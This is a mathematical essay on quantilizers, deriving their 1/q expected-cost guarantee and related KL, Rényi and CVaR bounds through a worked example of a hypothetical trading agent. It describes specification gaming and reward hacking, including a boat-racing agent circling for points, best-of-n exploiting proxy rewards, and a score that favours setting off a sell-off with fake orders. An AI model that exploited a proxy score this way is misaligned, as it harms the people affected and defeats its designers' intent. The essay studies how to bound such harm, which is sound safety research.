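# Quantilizer cost guarantees as change-of-measure inequalities

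## Quantilizers, unknown costs and distances between distributions

A quantilizer is a decision rule for artificial agents whose designers cannot write down everything they care about. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person would be likely to take in the same position. It keeps the fraction q of that distribution that scores best on the agent's goal, then picks an action at random from that fraction. With q = 0.1, it acts roughly as that person does in the top tenth of cases by score, whereas a maximizer takes the highest-scoring action available.

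A quantilizer's main attraction is the guarantee that its expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution, whatever harms the score leaves out, provided that harm is never negative. This guarantee compares an average under one probability distribution with an average under another. Statisticians call such results change-of-measure inequalities. They differ in how they measure the distance between the two distributions and in what one must know about the harm to use them.

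### Scores that leave something out

The usual example comes from *New paper*, a 2015 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Jessica Taylor, who invented quantilizers, was a research fellow. An agent has the task of making money on the stock market, and its goal doesn't include avoiding market crashes. Its score, trading profit, is the *proxy utility* U. The damage from a crash is part of the *unknown cost* c, which assigns each action a nonnegative number for the harm U omits. The designers would like the agent to pursue U − c, but they can only give it U.

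Milder versions have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that raised its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly and never finishing the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. Language models have the problem too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines methods such as best-of-n, which draws n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Selection in these methods can exploit any gap between the proxy reward and the true one.

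If c could be anything, no policy would come with a guarantee. The assumption here is that the mean of c is at most some number k under the *base distribution* γ, a distribution over actions that the designers trust. Carey justifies this by arguing that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but must then show them properly in the demonstrations. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later extension to agents that make many decisions in a row, sets k to 1 and treats the base distribution as marking out the domain where the proxy utility behaves well.

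The assumption constrains only the average cost. An action that people take once in a million decisions can have a cost of a million and still add just 1 to that average. If such an action ranks highest, a maximizer takes it every time.

### The definition, on six actions

To build a q-quantilizer, rank the actions by U and count down from the top, adding up their base probabilities, until the total reaches q. The threshold M is the lowest utility on the list for which the actions scoring strictly above it have total base probability at most q. Write G for that total, and T for the base probability of the actions scoring exactly M. The quantilizer then draws action a with probability

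$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q} & \text{if } U(a)>M,\\[6pt] \dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q-G}{T} & \text{if } U(a)=M,\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } U(a)<M.\end{cases}$$

The middle line is needed because each action has a discrete amount of probability. The running total rarely equals q exactly, so the last action usually takes it past q, and the quantilizer includes only the part of that action's probability needed to reach q.

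The table below applies this to a hypothetical trading agent, with utilities and costs in thousands of dollars. The agent's designers don't know the costs.

| Action | γ | U | Hidden c | Q at q = 0.1 | Q at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Set off a sell-off with fake orders | 0.01 | 100 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B. Bet heavily with borrowed money | 0.04 | 50 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C. Put everything into one company | 0.10 | 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
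| D. Buy shares across one industry | 0.25 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E. Buy an index fund | 0.30 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F. Hold cash | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, actions A and B use up 0.05 of the base probability, leaving 0.05 for C. C has a base probability of 0.10, so half of it is included. Dividing by q gives A a probability of 0.10, B 0.40 and C 0.50. At q = 0.05, A and B fill the quota exactly and C is excluded.

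Under the base distribution the mean cost is 0.01 × 70 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 = 1, exactly the bound k = 1. The 0.1-quantilizer has a mean cost of 7 + 2 + 0.5 = 9.5, and the 0.05-quantilizer 14 + 4 = 18. Their mean proxy utilities are 40 and 60, against 9 for the base distribution. A maximizer picks A, for a utility of 100 and a cost of 70. The designers want a high U − c, and the 0.05-quantilizer scores highest on it with 42, while the maximizer scores 30. That ranking depends on the hidden costs, though. If A had cost 5 instead of 70, the maximizer would have scored much higher than either quantilizer.

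Published definitions differ slightly on ties. The formula above follows *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which divides the leftover probability among all actions at the threshold in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey, following Taylor, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order and gives the remainder to whichever one crosses the cutoff. Suppose C were two actions with base probabilities 0.06 and 0.04 and the same utility of 20. At q = 0.1, the proportional rule gives them 0.30 and 0.20. The other rule, with the likelier action ranked first, gives that action the full 0.50 and the other nothing. The 1/q guarantee holds under both rules, but the proportional rule stays closer to the base distribution and does not depend on the order of tied actions.

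### Where the proposal comes from

Taylor described quantilizers in a 2015 post on an alignment research forum, and then in *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper for the AAAI-16 workshop on AI, ethics and society. Carey credits the paper with the first formal proposal against specification gaming, which is behaviour that scores well on the stated goal but badly on the intended one. A group working on planning with learned models independently arrived at the same rule in 2017.

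MIRI presents the rule as a way to formalize satisficing, in which an agent settles for any action above some threshold of expected utility. An old objection to satisficers is that they can satisfice very effectively by building a maximizer and handing it the decision. A quantilizer can avoid this only if such delegation is rare under the base distribution γ, so the choice of γ matters a great deal, as Taylor acknowledged.

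Taylor showed that, for any non-negative cost function, the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution γ. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the bound is ten times the base distribution's expected cost. The proof uses one property of the definition, which Carey states as a lemma: no action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under γ. Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy utility.

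On the six actions, the caps are 10 and 20, and the actual costs are 9.5 and 18. The costs are close to the caps because nearly all the cost falls on A and B, whose probabilities the quantilizer raises by the full factor. If the cost had fallen on F, both quantilizers would have incurred none.

### How far a policy has moved

The *density ratio* w(a) = Q(a)/γ(a) is how many times more likely an action a is under the policy Q than under the base distribution γ. For the 0.1-quantilizer, it is 10 on A and B, 5 on C and 0 on the rest. Its average under γ is always 1, because any probability the policy adds to some actions must be taken from others. A divergence combines all these ratios into a single number that is zero when the two distributions are the same.

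The best known is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]=\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{\gamma(a)}.$$

Logarithms here are natural. The 0.1-quantilizer has w = 10 with probability one half and w = 5 otherwise, so its KL divergence is ½ log 10 + ½ log 5 = 1.956. KL is also the most common divergence in work on language models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the common method of maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model.

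KL belongs to a wider family, the *Rényi divergences*, with one member for each order α. For α above 1,

$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,\gamma)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\left[w^\alpha\right].$$

Raising w to a power gives extra weight to the actions whose probability has grown most. At order 2 the 0.1-quantilizer has a mean squared ratio of 0.05 × 100 + 0.10 × 25 = 7.5, and log 7.5 is 2.015. At order 10 the divergence is 2.226. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that it never falls as the order rises. They recover KL as the limit when α goes to 1. As α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio still counts:

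$$D_\infty(Q\,\|\,\gamma)=\log\max_a w(a).$$

For the 0.1-quantilizer, this max-divergence is log 10, or about 2.303. The term *max-divergence* is used in differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without exposing the individuals behind them. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) defines it as the largest log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. When the list of actions is finite, a single action always attains that maximum, so the two definitions agree.

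The order of the arguments matters. With the policy first, every divergence from KL upwards is infinite if the policy takes an action that has zero probability under γ. With γ first, a quantilizer's KL divergence would be infinite if it discarded any actions, because those actions still have positive probability under γ.

The next table gives these quantities for the base distribution, the two quantilizers and the maximizer, which on this list is the same policy as a 0.01-quantilizer. The last column is for a policy that follows γ with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes action A.

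| | Base γ | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 | Maximizer | 90% γ, 10% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean U | 9 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 18.1 |
| Mean c | 1 | 9.5 | 18 | 70 | 7.9 |
| Largest w | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10.9 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.956 | 2.996 | 4.605 | 0.166 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0 | 2.015 | 2.996 | 4.605 | 0.688 |
| Max-divergence | 0 | 2.303 | 2.996 | 4.605 | 2.389 |

At q = 0.05 all three divergences equal log 20. This is because, as van Erven and Harremoës show, when a policy is the base distribution restricted to some set of actions, its Rényi divergence of every order is minus the logarithm of that set's base probability. A quantilizer's divergences differ between orders only when it splits an action, including only part of that action's base probability. With thousands of improbable actions, the split has little effect and the divergence of every order is close to log(1/q).

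Other policies, such as the mixture, can behave very differently. The mixture's KL divergence is about a twelfth of the 0.1-quantilizer's, because it mostly does what γ does and an occasional disastrous action adds little to an average of logarithms. Yet its mean cost of 7.9 is not far below 9.5, and its max-divergence is slightly larger than the quantilizer's.

*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities and PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) describes a change-of-measure inequality as an upper bound on an expectation under one distribution in terms of moments under another and a divergence between the two. For the 0.1-quantilizer, the mean cost of 1 under γ and a max-divergence of log 10 give a bound of 10, while the actual cost is 9.5. Some authors focus on the case where c is 1 if a particular event happens and 0 otherwise, so the bound is on the event's probability. *Tighter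 Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives such bounds for many divergences.

The divergence in a bound has to match the moment of the cost. Replacing the max-divergence with the 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence would give exp(1.956) × 1 = 7.07, which is below the true cost and therefore not a valid upper bound. A bound that uses KL divergence needs more information about the cost than its mean.

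## The 1/q bound as a max-divergence inequality

The proof of the 1/q guarantee fits on one line. It writes the expected cost under the policy Q as an average under the base distribution γ, with the density ratio w as a weight on each action's cost, and then replaces every weight with the largest one:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a \gamma(a)\,w(a)\,c(a)=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w\,c]\;\le\;\Big(\max_a w(a)\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}.$$

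The rewriting works because a quantilizer takes only actions that γ can take, and Q(a) = w(a)γ(a) for each of them. Beyond that, the argument needs only a non-negative cost and a density ratio that never exceeds 1/q. The cost must be non-negative because raising the weight on an action with negative cost makes the sum smaller, possibly smaller than the true cost.

The cap on the ratio needs checking only at the quantilizer's threshold, where the ratio is (q − G)/(qT). Here G is the base probability above the threshold, and T is the base probability at the threshold. Carey observes that G + T is at least q. So q − G is at most T, and the ratio is at most 1/q.

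For the trading agent at q = 0.1, the whole gap between the actual cost of 9.5 and the bound of 10 comes from action C, which the quantilizer splits. Raising C's weight from 5 to 10 adds 0.5. The bound also raises the weights on D, E and F from 0 to 10, but this adds nothing because those actions have zero cost.

The proof does not use the proxy utility, so the same bound holds for any policy whose density ratio stays below the cap. Best-of-n, for example, can pick an action a only if a appears among its n draws, which happens with probability at most nγ(a). Its expected cost is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, so ten draws give the same factor of ten as a 0.1-quantilizer.

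The inequality holds however the cost function was chosen, even if an adversary chose it after seeing Q. But the same function must appear on both sides, so an action must do as much harm when the agent takes it as when a person does. For example, if other traders copied the agent's orders but had ignored the person's, a low average cost in the person's record would not bound the agent's expected cost.

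### Why no smaller constant works

Taylor also proved the converse. If a policy Q satisfies the 1/q guarantee for every non-negative cost, then no action is more than 1/q times as likely under Q as under γ. Suppose some action a\* were more than 1/q times as likely. Let the cost be 1/γ(a\*) on that action and zero on all others. Its mean is 1 under γ and Q(a\*)/γ(a\*) under Q, which is more than 1/q, so the guarantee fails for this cost.

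In the trading example, such a cost function assigns 100 to A and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 1 under γ and 10 under the 0.1-quantilizer. A cost of 25 on B alone has the same two means. Designers who know only that the mean cost under γ is at most 1 cannot rule out either cost function, so they cannot guarantee that the quantilizer's mean cost will be below 10.

A policy that takes an action with zero probability under γ has no finite constant, because that action can have any cost without changing the mean cost under γ. Carey applies this to algorithms that combine imitation with optimization by choosing the single action that maximizes a weighted sum of the two objectives. As the set of actions approaches a continuum, the base probability of any single action goes to zero, and such an algorithm's possible loss becomes unbounded.

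Together, the proof and its converse identify the best constant for any policy. It is the largest density ratio, which is the exponential of the max-divergence:

$$e^{D_\infty(Q\|\gamma)}=\sup_{c\ge 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[c]}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sup_{c\ge 0,\;\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]\le k}\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=k\,e^{D_\infty(Q\|\gamma)}.$$

In *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022), Kurri, Kosut and Sankar proved the identity on the left for finite sets. They were studying how much a published variable reveals about a private one. Like Taylor's proof, theirs uses a function equal to 1 on the action with the largest ratio and 0 elsewhere. For the upper bound, they use the fact that a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio of their matching terms.

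The expression on the right is the exact worst-case cost given a mean cost bound k, and it can rank policies differently from their actual costs. The mixture that follows γ with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes action A has a lower average cost than the 0.1-quantilizer but a higher worst-case cost, 10.9 against 10. Carey states the guarantee as a lower bound on performance, the mean proxy utility minus k/q. For the trading agent, that bound is 40 − 10 = 30 at q = 0.1 and 60 − 20 = 40 at q = 0.05. Subtracting worst-case cost from mean proxy utility gives 7.2 for the mixture and 0 for the maximizer, for which both quantities are 100.

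### When no single action has positive probability

Taylor's cost function divides by γ(a\*), so it is undefined if the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the size of an order, and every exact value has probability zero. The density ratio can still be defined using probability densities instead of the probabilities of single actions. Its maximum is replaced by an *essential supremum*, the smallest upper bound that holds except on a set of probability zero.

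*Pointwise Maximal Leakage on General Alphabets* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023), a paper on privacy, shows that the converse survives this change. In its setting, an adversary sees one outcome of a variable related to a secret, estimates the secret, and receives a non-negative gain that depends on the secret and the estimate. Seeing the outcome can multiply the adversary's best expected gain, and the paper proves that the logarithm of the largest possible factor is the max-divergence of the secret's distribution after the observation from its distribution before. With γ as the distribution before, Q as the distribution after and the cost as the gain, this is the result for quantilizers.

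The proof groups outcomes into bins within which the density ratio is nearly constant. For each bin B, it uses a function equal to 1/γ(B) inside the bin and zero outside, which has mean 1 under γ and Q(B)/γ(B) under Q. As the bins get narrower, the largest Q(B)/γ(B) approaches the essential supremum of the density ratio. The proof therefore uses a small set of actions with similar density ratios where Taylor uses a single action.

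Suppose γ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the score is the number itself. Under best-of-2, the higher of two draws has density 2x, so the ratio of its density to γ's comes close to 2 only near the top of the range. A cost of 100 on the top hundredth of the range, and zero elsewhere, has a mean of 1 under γ and 1.99 under best-of-2. Concentrating the cost on a smaller set at the top, with the same mean under γ, brings the best-of-2 mean closer to 2. No cost function reaches 2, but it is still the smallest constant that works for every cost.

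### Flat density ratios and large atoms

A quantilizer on a continuous range, with no ties in the score, has a particularly simple density ratio. It is 1/q on a chosen set of base probability q and zero everywhere else. The Rényi divergence of any order α other than 1 is then

$$D_\alpha(Q\|\gamma)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\big(q\cdot q^{-\alpha}\big)=\log\frac{1}{q}.$$

The order cancels, as it did for the 0.05-quantilizer. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that this happens only when a policy is the base distribution restricted to some set. Any other policy with finite divergences has a strictly lower KL divergence than max-divergence. For a quantilizer with a flat ratio, lower-order divergences from γ are therefore no smaller, so improving on the factor 1/q requires knowing more about the cost.

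*Atoms*, meaning individual actions with positive base probability, can change this. If the top-scoring action has base probability p greater than q, the quantilizer always takes it. The density ratio on that action is then 1/p, which is less than 1/q, and the divergence of every order falls to log(1/p). In the trading example, A has base probability 0.01, so a 0.001-quantilizer multiplies expected cost by at most 100, although 1/q is 1,000.

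Ties in the score can have the same effect. Suppose that an agent's score records only success or failure and that people succeed in 30% of attempts. If the quantilizer divides its probability among tied actions in proportion to γ, every q up to 0.3 gives the same policy, which imitates people's successful attempts and multiplies expected cost by at most 3.33. If it instead ranked tied actions in an arbitrary order, then at q = 0.1 it would keep only a third of the successful attempts, and the factor would rise to 10 if each attempt had a small probability.

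A large atom lower down the ranking reduces the other divergences but leaves the max-divergence unchanged. If the best action has a base probability of 0.01 and the next best 0.5, the 0.1-quantilizer takes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, so their density ratios are 10 and 1.8. The KL divergence is 0.76 and the divergence of order 2 is 0.96, while the max-divergence is still log 10, or 2.30. The policy takes the second action 90% of the time, but all the cost could come from the first, which is now ten times as likely as under the base distribution.

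### How costs have to be spread for the bound to be tight

A policy's expected cost minus the base distribution's equals the covariance of w and c under γ, because w has mean 1 under γ. If the score is unrelated to harm, the covariance is zero and a quantilizer has the same expected cost as γ. The expected cost rises when the score favours harmful actions.

Suppose the designers know how often costs of each size occur under the base distribution γ, perhaps from records of human trading, but not how the proxy utility will rank the costly actions. Among policies with a density ratio of at most 1/q, the one with the highest expected cost multiplies the base probability of each action by 1/q, starting with the costliest, until the total probability reaches 1. This policy is a q-quantilizer that ranks actions by cost instead of proxy utility. Its expected cost is the mean of c over the costliest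 fraction q of γ.

In finance this quantity is called the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, expresses it as the largest expected loss over all probability distributions whose density relative to a reference distribution is at most 1/q. When q is 1, the only such distribution is the reference, so the result is the ordinary mean. As q falls towards zero, the result rises towards the worst possible loss. If a cost level straddles the edge of the worst fraction, its probability has to be split so that the fraction is exactly q, as with an action at a quantilizer's threshold.

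Rockafellar also gives a formula that finds the same number without sorting the costs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(c)=\min_{C}\Big\{C+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max(0,\,c-C)\big]\Big\}.$$

Every choice of C gives a valid upper bound. The bound allows for the agent always incurring a cost of C, and adds the 1/q bound on any cost above C. For a non-negative cost, setting C to zero gives the original bound, E_γ[c]/q. The bound is tightest when C is the cost level that separates the worst fraction q from the rest. For the trading agent at q = 0.1, that level is 1, and the bound is 1 + 10 × (0.01 × 69 + 0.04 × 4) = 9.5.

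This equals the 0.1-quantilizer's actual cost, because the trading example's proxy utility ranks the costly actions in the same order as their hidden costs. Given how the costs are distributed, no policy with the same cap could do more harm. The bound of 10 is 0.5 higher because it also counts the half of action C that lies outside the costliest tenth.

The 1/q bound equals the conditional value at risk only if all the cost comes from actions with a combined base probability of at most q. The trading agent's costly actions have a combined base probability of 0.15, so the two are equal when q is at least 0.15. The next table compares them for the trading agent and for two other cost distributions with a mean of 1, an exponential distribution and a power law in which doubling a cost makes it a quarter as likely to be exceeded.

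| q | 1/q bound | CVaR, trading agent | CVaR, exponential costs | CVaR, power-law costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.30 | 3.16 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 18 | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 70 | 5.61 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 70 | 7.91 | 31.6 |

For exponential costs, the worst-case factor is 1 + log(1/q), so making q ten times smaller adds only 2.3 to it. For a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−a), with a above 1, the factor is (1/q)^(1/a). The table uses a = 2. As a approaches 1, the largest costs dominate the average and the factor approaches 1/q. The 1/q bound is therefore nearly tight for rare catastrophes and far too pessimistic for costs that come in moderate amounts. Someone who knows only the mean cost cannot tell which case applies.

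### The probability of a bad event

For a cost that is 1 when some bad event B happens and 0 otherwise, the bound becomes

$$Q(B)\le\frac{\gamma(B)}{q}.$$

If a person would set off a market crash in one decision out of 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one out of 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer in at most one out of 100. The limit reaches 1 at q = 0.0001, so the inequality is informative only when q is larger than the event's base probability.

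The bound applies to outcomes in the world as well as to choices of action. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that passing two distributions through the same random process never increases a Rényi divergence between them, including the max-divergence. Suppose that action B, betting with borrowed money, bankrupts the firm one time in ten; action C, putting everything into one company, does so one time in twenty; and the other actions never do. The chance of bankruptcy is 0.009 under γ and 0.065 under the 0.1-quantilizer, which is within the limit of 0.009/0.1 = 0.09. Extending the bound to outcomes in this way requires the market to respond to a given action in the same way whoever takes it.

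Checking events is enough to establish the bound for every cost, because the expected cost is the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each cost level t:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\int_0^\infty Q(c>t)\,dt\;\le\;\int_0^\infty\min\Big(1,\frac{\gamma(c>t)}{q}\Big)\,dt.$$

Since no probability exceeds 1, we can cap each term in the integral on the right at 1, which again gives the conditional value at risk. For the trading agent at q = 0.1, the base probability that the cost exceeds any given level between 0 and 1 is 0.15, so the plain bound gives 1.5. Capping this at 1 lowers the total by 0.5, from 10 to 9.5.

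Bounds on events also tolerate small violations of the cap, which matters because, as Carey points out, a trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution it is meant to have. Liu and colleagues start from a classical inequality that holds for any threshold λ. It limits Q(B) to λγ(B) plus the probability, under Q, of actions with a density ratio above λ. They replace that extra term with a smaller one, which counts only the amount by which the ratio exceeds λ:

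$$Q(B)\le\lambda\,\gamma(B)+\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max(0,\,w-\lambda)\big].$$

For a quantilizer with λ = 1/q, the extra term is zero. If γ(A) = 0.01, a policy that follows γ 90% of the time and takes action A the other 10% has a probability ratio to γ of 10.9 on A and 0.9 elsewhere. With λ = 10, the classical inequality bounds this policy's probability of A by 0.1 + 0.109 = 0.209, while the newer one gives 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, which is the exact probability.

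Small errors in a quantilizer can affect expected costs much more than probabilities. Suppose that, because of a training error, a 0.1-quantilizer assigns probability 0.001 to an action that has probability one in a trillion under γ. The probability of any bad event is still at most ten times its probability under γ, plus 0.001. But the largest density ratio is now a billion, and if all the cost lies on that one action, the expected cost is a billion times its value under γ.

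## The KL version from the Donsker–Varadhan formula

The 1/q bound requires only the mean of the unknown cost c. If we also know that large costs are very rare under the base distribution γ, we can use a bound that replaces the max-divergence with the KL divergence, and the mean of c with the mean of exp(λc) for some λ > 0. The exponential gives large costs far more weight than they have in an ordinary mean.

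### The formula and its proof

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each action and for which e^h has a finite mean under γ. The Donsker–Varadhan formula is

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{h}\big]=\sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)\Big\}.$$

A policy can raise its average of h by moving probability towards actions where h is large, but this increases its KL divergence from γ. The left side is the largest possible value of the average minus the divergence.

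The proof compares Q with a reweighted version of the base distribution, in which each action's probability is multiplied by e^h and then rescaled so that the total is 1:

$$\gamma_h(a)=\frac{\gamma(a)\,e^{h(a)}}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{h}]}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma_h)=\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{\gamma_h(a)}=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)-\mathbb{E}_Q[h]+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{h}\big].$$

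A KL divergence is never negative, so E_Q[h] − KL(Q‖γ) is at most log E_γ[e^h] for every Q. The divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, so Q = γ_h attains the supremum. If h is a multiple of the proxy utility, γ_h is the Gibbs policy.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives this proof for bounded h, and *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) extends it to any h for which e^h has a finite mean. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces the finite case of the formula to an exercise in a 1959 book by Kullback and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976. Grünwald, Pérez-Ortiz and Mhammedi (2023), in *Exponential Stochastic Inequality*, find the formula in the work of Gibbs in 1902.

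Here, "Donsker–Varadhan change of measure" means only the inequality E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖γ) + log E_γ[e^h], because quantilizers involve no random data to average over. Authors use the phrase for several different steps, most often in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomly chosen predictors on new data. The quantity of interest there depends on both the predictor and the random data, and Grünwald and colleagues distinguish three ways of handling the exponential moment, all of which rely on this inequality. Some proofs average over predictors and data together, some assume that each predictor's exponential moment is at most 1, so that the term disappears, and some subtract a separate correction for each predictor before averaging.

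Ohnishi and Honorio list a version of the inequality with E_γ[e^h] − 1 in place of log E_γ[e^h]. It is valid because log x ≤ x − 1, but its bound is usually larger.

### A bound on the cost, for every λ

Setting h = λc and dividing by λ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\lambda c}\big]}{\lambda}\qquad\text{for every }\lambda>0.$$

The number λ sets how heavily the bound weighs large costs. As λ grows, the KL term shrinks because it is divided by λ, while the other term, (1/λ) log E_γ[exp(λc)], grows, so the best λ balances the two. Grünwald and colleagues call the second term the *annealed expectation*. It is close to the ordinary mean when λ is near zero and approaches the largest possible cost as λ goes to infinity.

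For the trading agent's 0.1-quantilizer, whose KL divergence is 1.956, the terms come out as follows.

| λ | KL/λ | Annealed expectation of c | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 195.60 | 1.31 | 196.91 |
| 0.05 | 39.12 | 5.82 | 44.94 |
| 0.07 | 27.94 | 12.25 | 40.19 |
| 0.1 | 19.56 | 24.84 | 44.40 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 65.39 | 67.35 |

The best bound is about 40.2, four times the 1/q bound of 10, even though calculating it takes the full list of hidden costs. (With Ohnishi and Honorio's weaker inequality, the best bound would be 43.9.) The KL bound is looser because it also has to cover policies that the 1/q bound excludes. For example, reweighting γ by exp(0.07c) gives a policy with almost the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, but it takes action A, the market sell-off, 57% of the time and has a mean cost of about 40. The 1/q bound excludes this policy because it makes A 57 times as likely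 as γ does, and no 0.1-quantilizer makes any action more than 10 times as likely.

If some exponential reweighting of γ by the cost has the same KL divergence from γ as Q does, then the bound with the best λ equals the highest mean cost of any policy with that divergence. So no bound that uses only the KL divergence and the distribution of costs under γ can be smaller.

We can choose λ after seeing the policy because the inequality holds for all positive λ at once and λ does not affect what the agent does. PAC-Bayes theory requires more care, since its bounds hold only with high probability over random data. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point to earlier proofs that derived a bound for a λ fixed in advance and then picked the best λ for the data, without accounting for the added probability of error.

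### Costs with thin tails

Few people could write down E_γ[exp(λc)] for every λ, so in practice the bound needs a simpler assumption. The usual one is that the cost is *sub-Gaussian* under γ: its exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal distribution with the same mean μ and some standard deviation σ. In symbols,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\lambda(c-\mu)}\big]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\qquad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

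The bound then becomes μ + KL/λ + λσ²/2. Its minimum is at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where the two terms containing λ are equal, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for rewards, where it limits how much a language model can improve on the model it started from. The same algebra limits how much a cost can increase.

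For a 0.01-quantilizer, the KL divergence is at most log 100, or 4.605, so the expected cost is at most the mean plus 3.03σ. Best-of-100 has the same cap of 100 on its density ratio, but Mroueh shows that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this bound is 3.615, which lowers the limit on expected cost to the mean plus 2.69σ.

Some harms have thicker tails than a normal distribution but still become exponentially rare as they get larger. For these, Mroueh gives a *sub-gamma* version, which adds a term proportional to the KL divergence itself:

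$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)}+s\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma).$$

Here s measures how slowly the tail falls off. An exponential distribution with mean 1 satisfies the condition with σ = s = 1, which gives a bound of 8.64 at q = 0.01. Using the distribution's exact exponential moment, 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1, lowers the bound to 7.64.

The next table compares the bounds for quantilizers with flat density ratios when the mean cost under γ is 1. The last column uses the exact exponential moment.

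| q | KL divergence | 1/q bound | Sub-Gaussian costs, σ = 1 | Exponential costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 2.18 | 2.68 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 3.15 | 4.89 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 4.03 | 7.64 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 4.72 | 10.23 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 1,000,000 | 6.26 | 17.69 |

The 1/q bound multiplies the mean, while the KL bounds add a term to it that grows slowly as q shrinks. The difference comes from how much of the base distribution can have a high cost. If the designers know only that the mean is 1, the costliest hundredth of γ could have an average cost of 100. If they also know that the cost is sub-Gaussian, the probability under γ of a cost more than t·σ above the mean is at most exp(−t²/2). A policy that concentrates on the costliest fraction q therefore rarely incurs a cost much more than σ√(2 log(1/q)) above the mean. That distance doubles only when q falls to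 its fourth power, for example from 0.1 to 0.0001.

The sub-Gaussian bound is better than the 1/q bound when σ is small enough relative to the mean cost. At q = 0.01, σ must be less than about 32.6 times the mean, and at q = 0.1, less than about 4.2 times the mean.

For a flat quantilizer, the conditional value at risk is still the better bound when the whole distribution of costs is known. The policy that samples from the costliest fraction q of γ has a KL divergence from γ of at most log(1/q), so any valid KL bound must be at least as large as that policy's expected cost, which is the conditional value at risk. For exponential costs at q = 0.01, the conditional value at risk is 5.61 and the KL bound is 7.64. For normally distributed costs, they are 2.67σ and 3.03σ above the mean. The KL bound is more useful when designers know σ but not the full distribution, or when they can measure a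 policy's KL divergence but cannot cap its density ratio.

### Costs in a known range

If every cost lies between 0 and b, the cost is sub-Gaussian with σ = b/2, a standard result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\mu+b\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)}{2}}.$$
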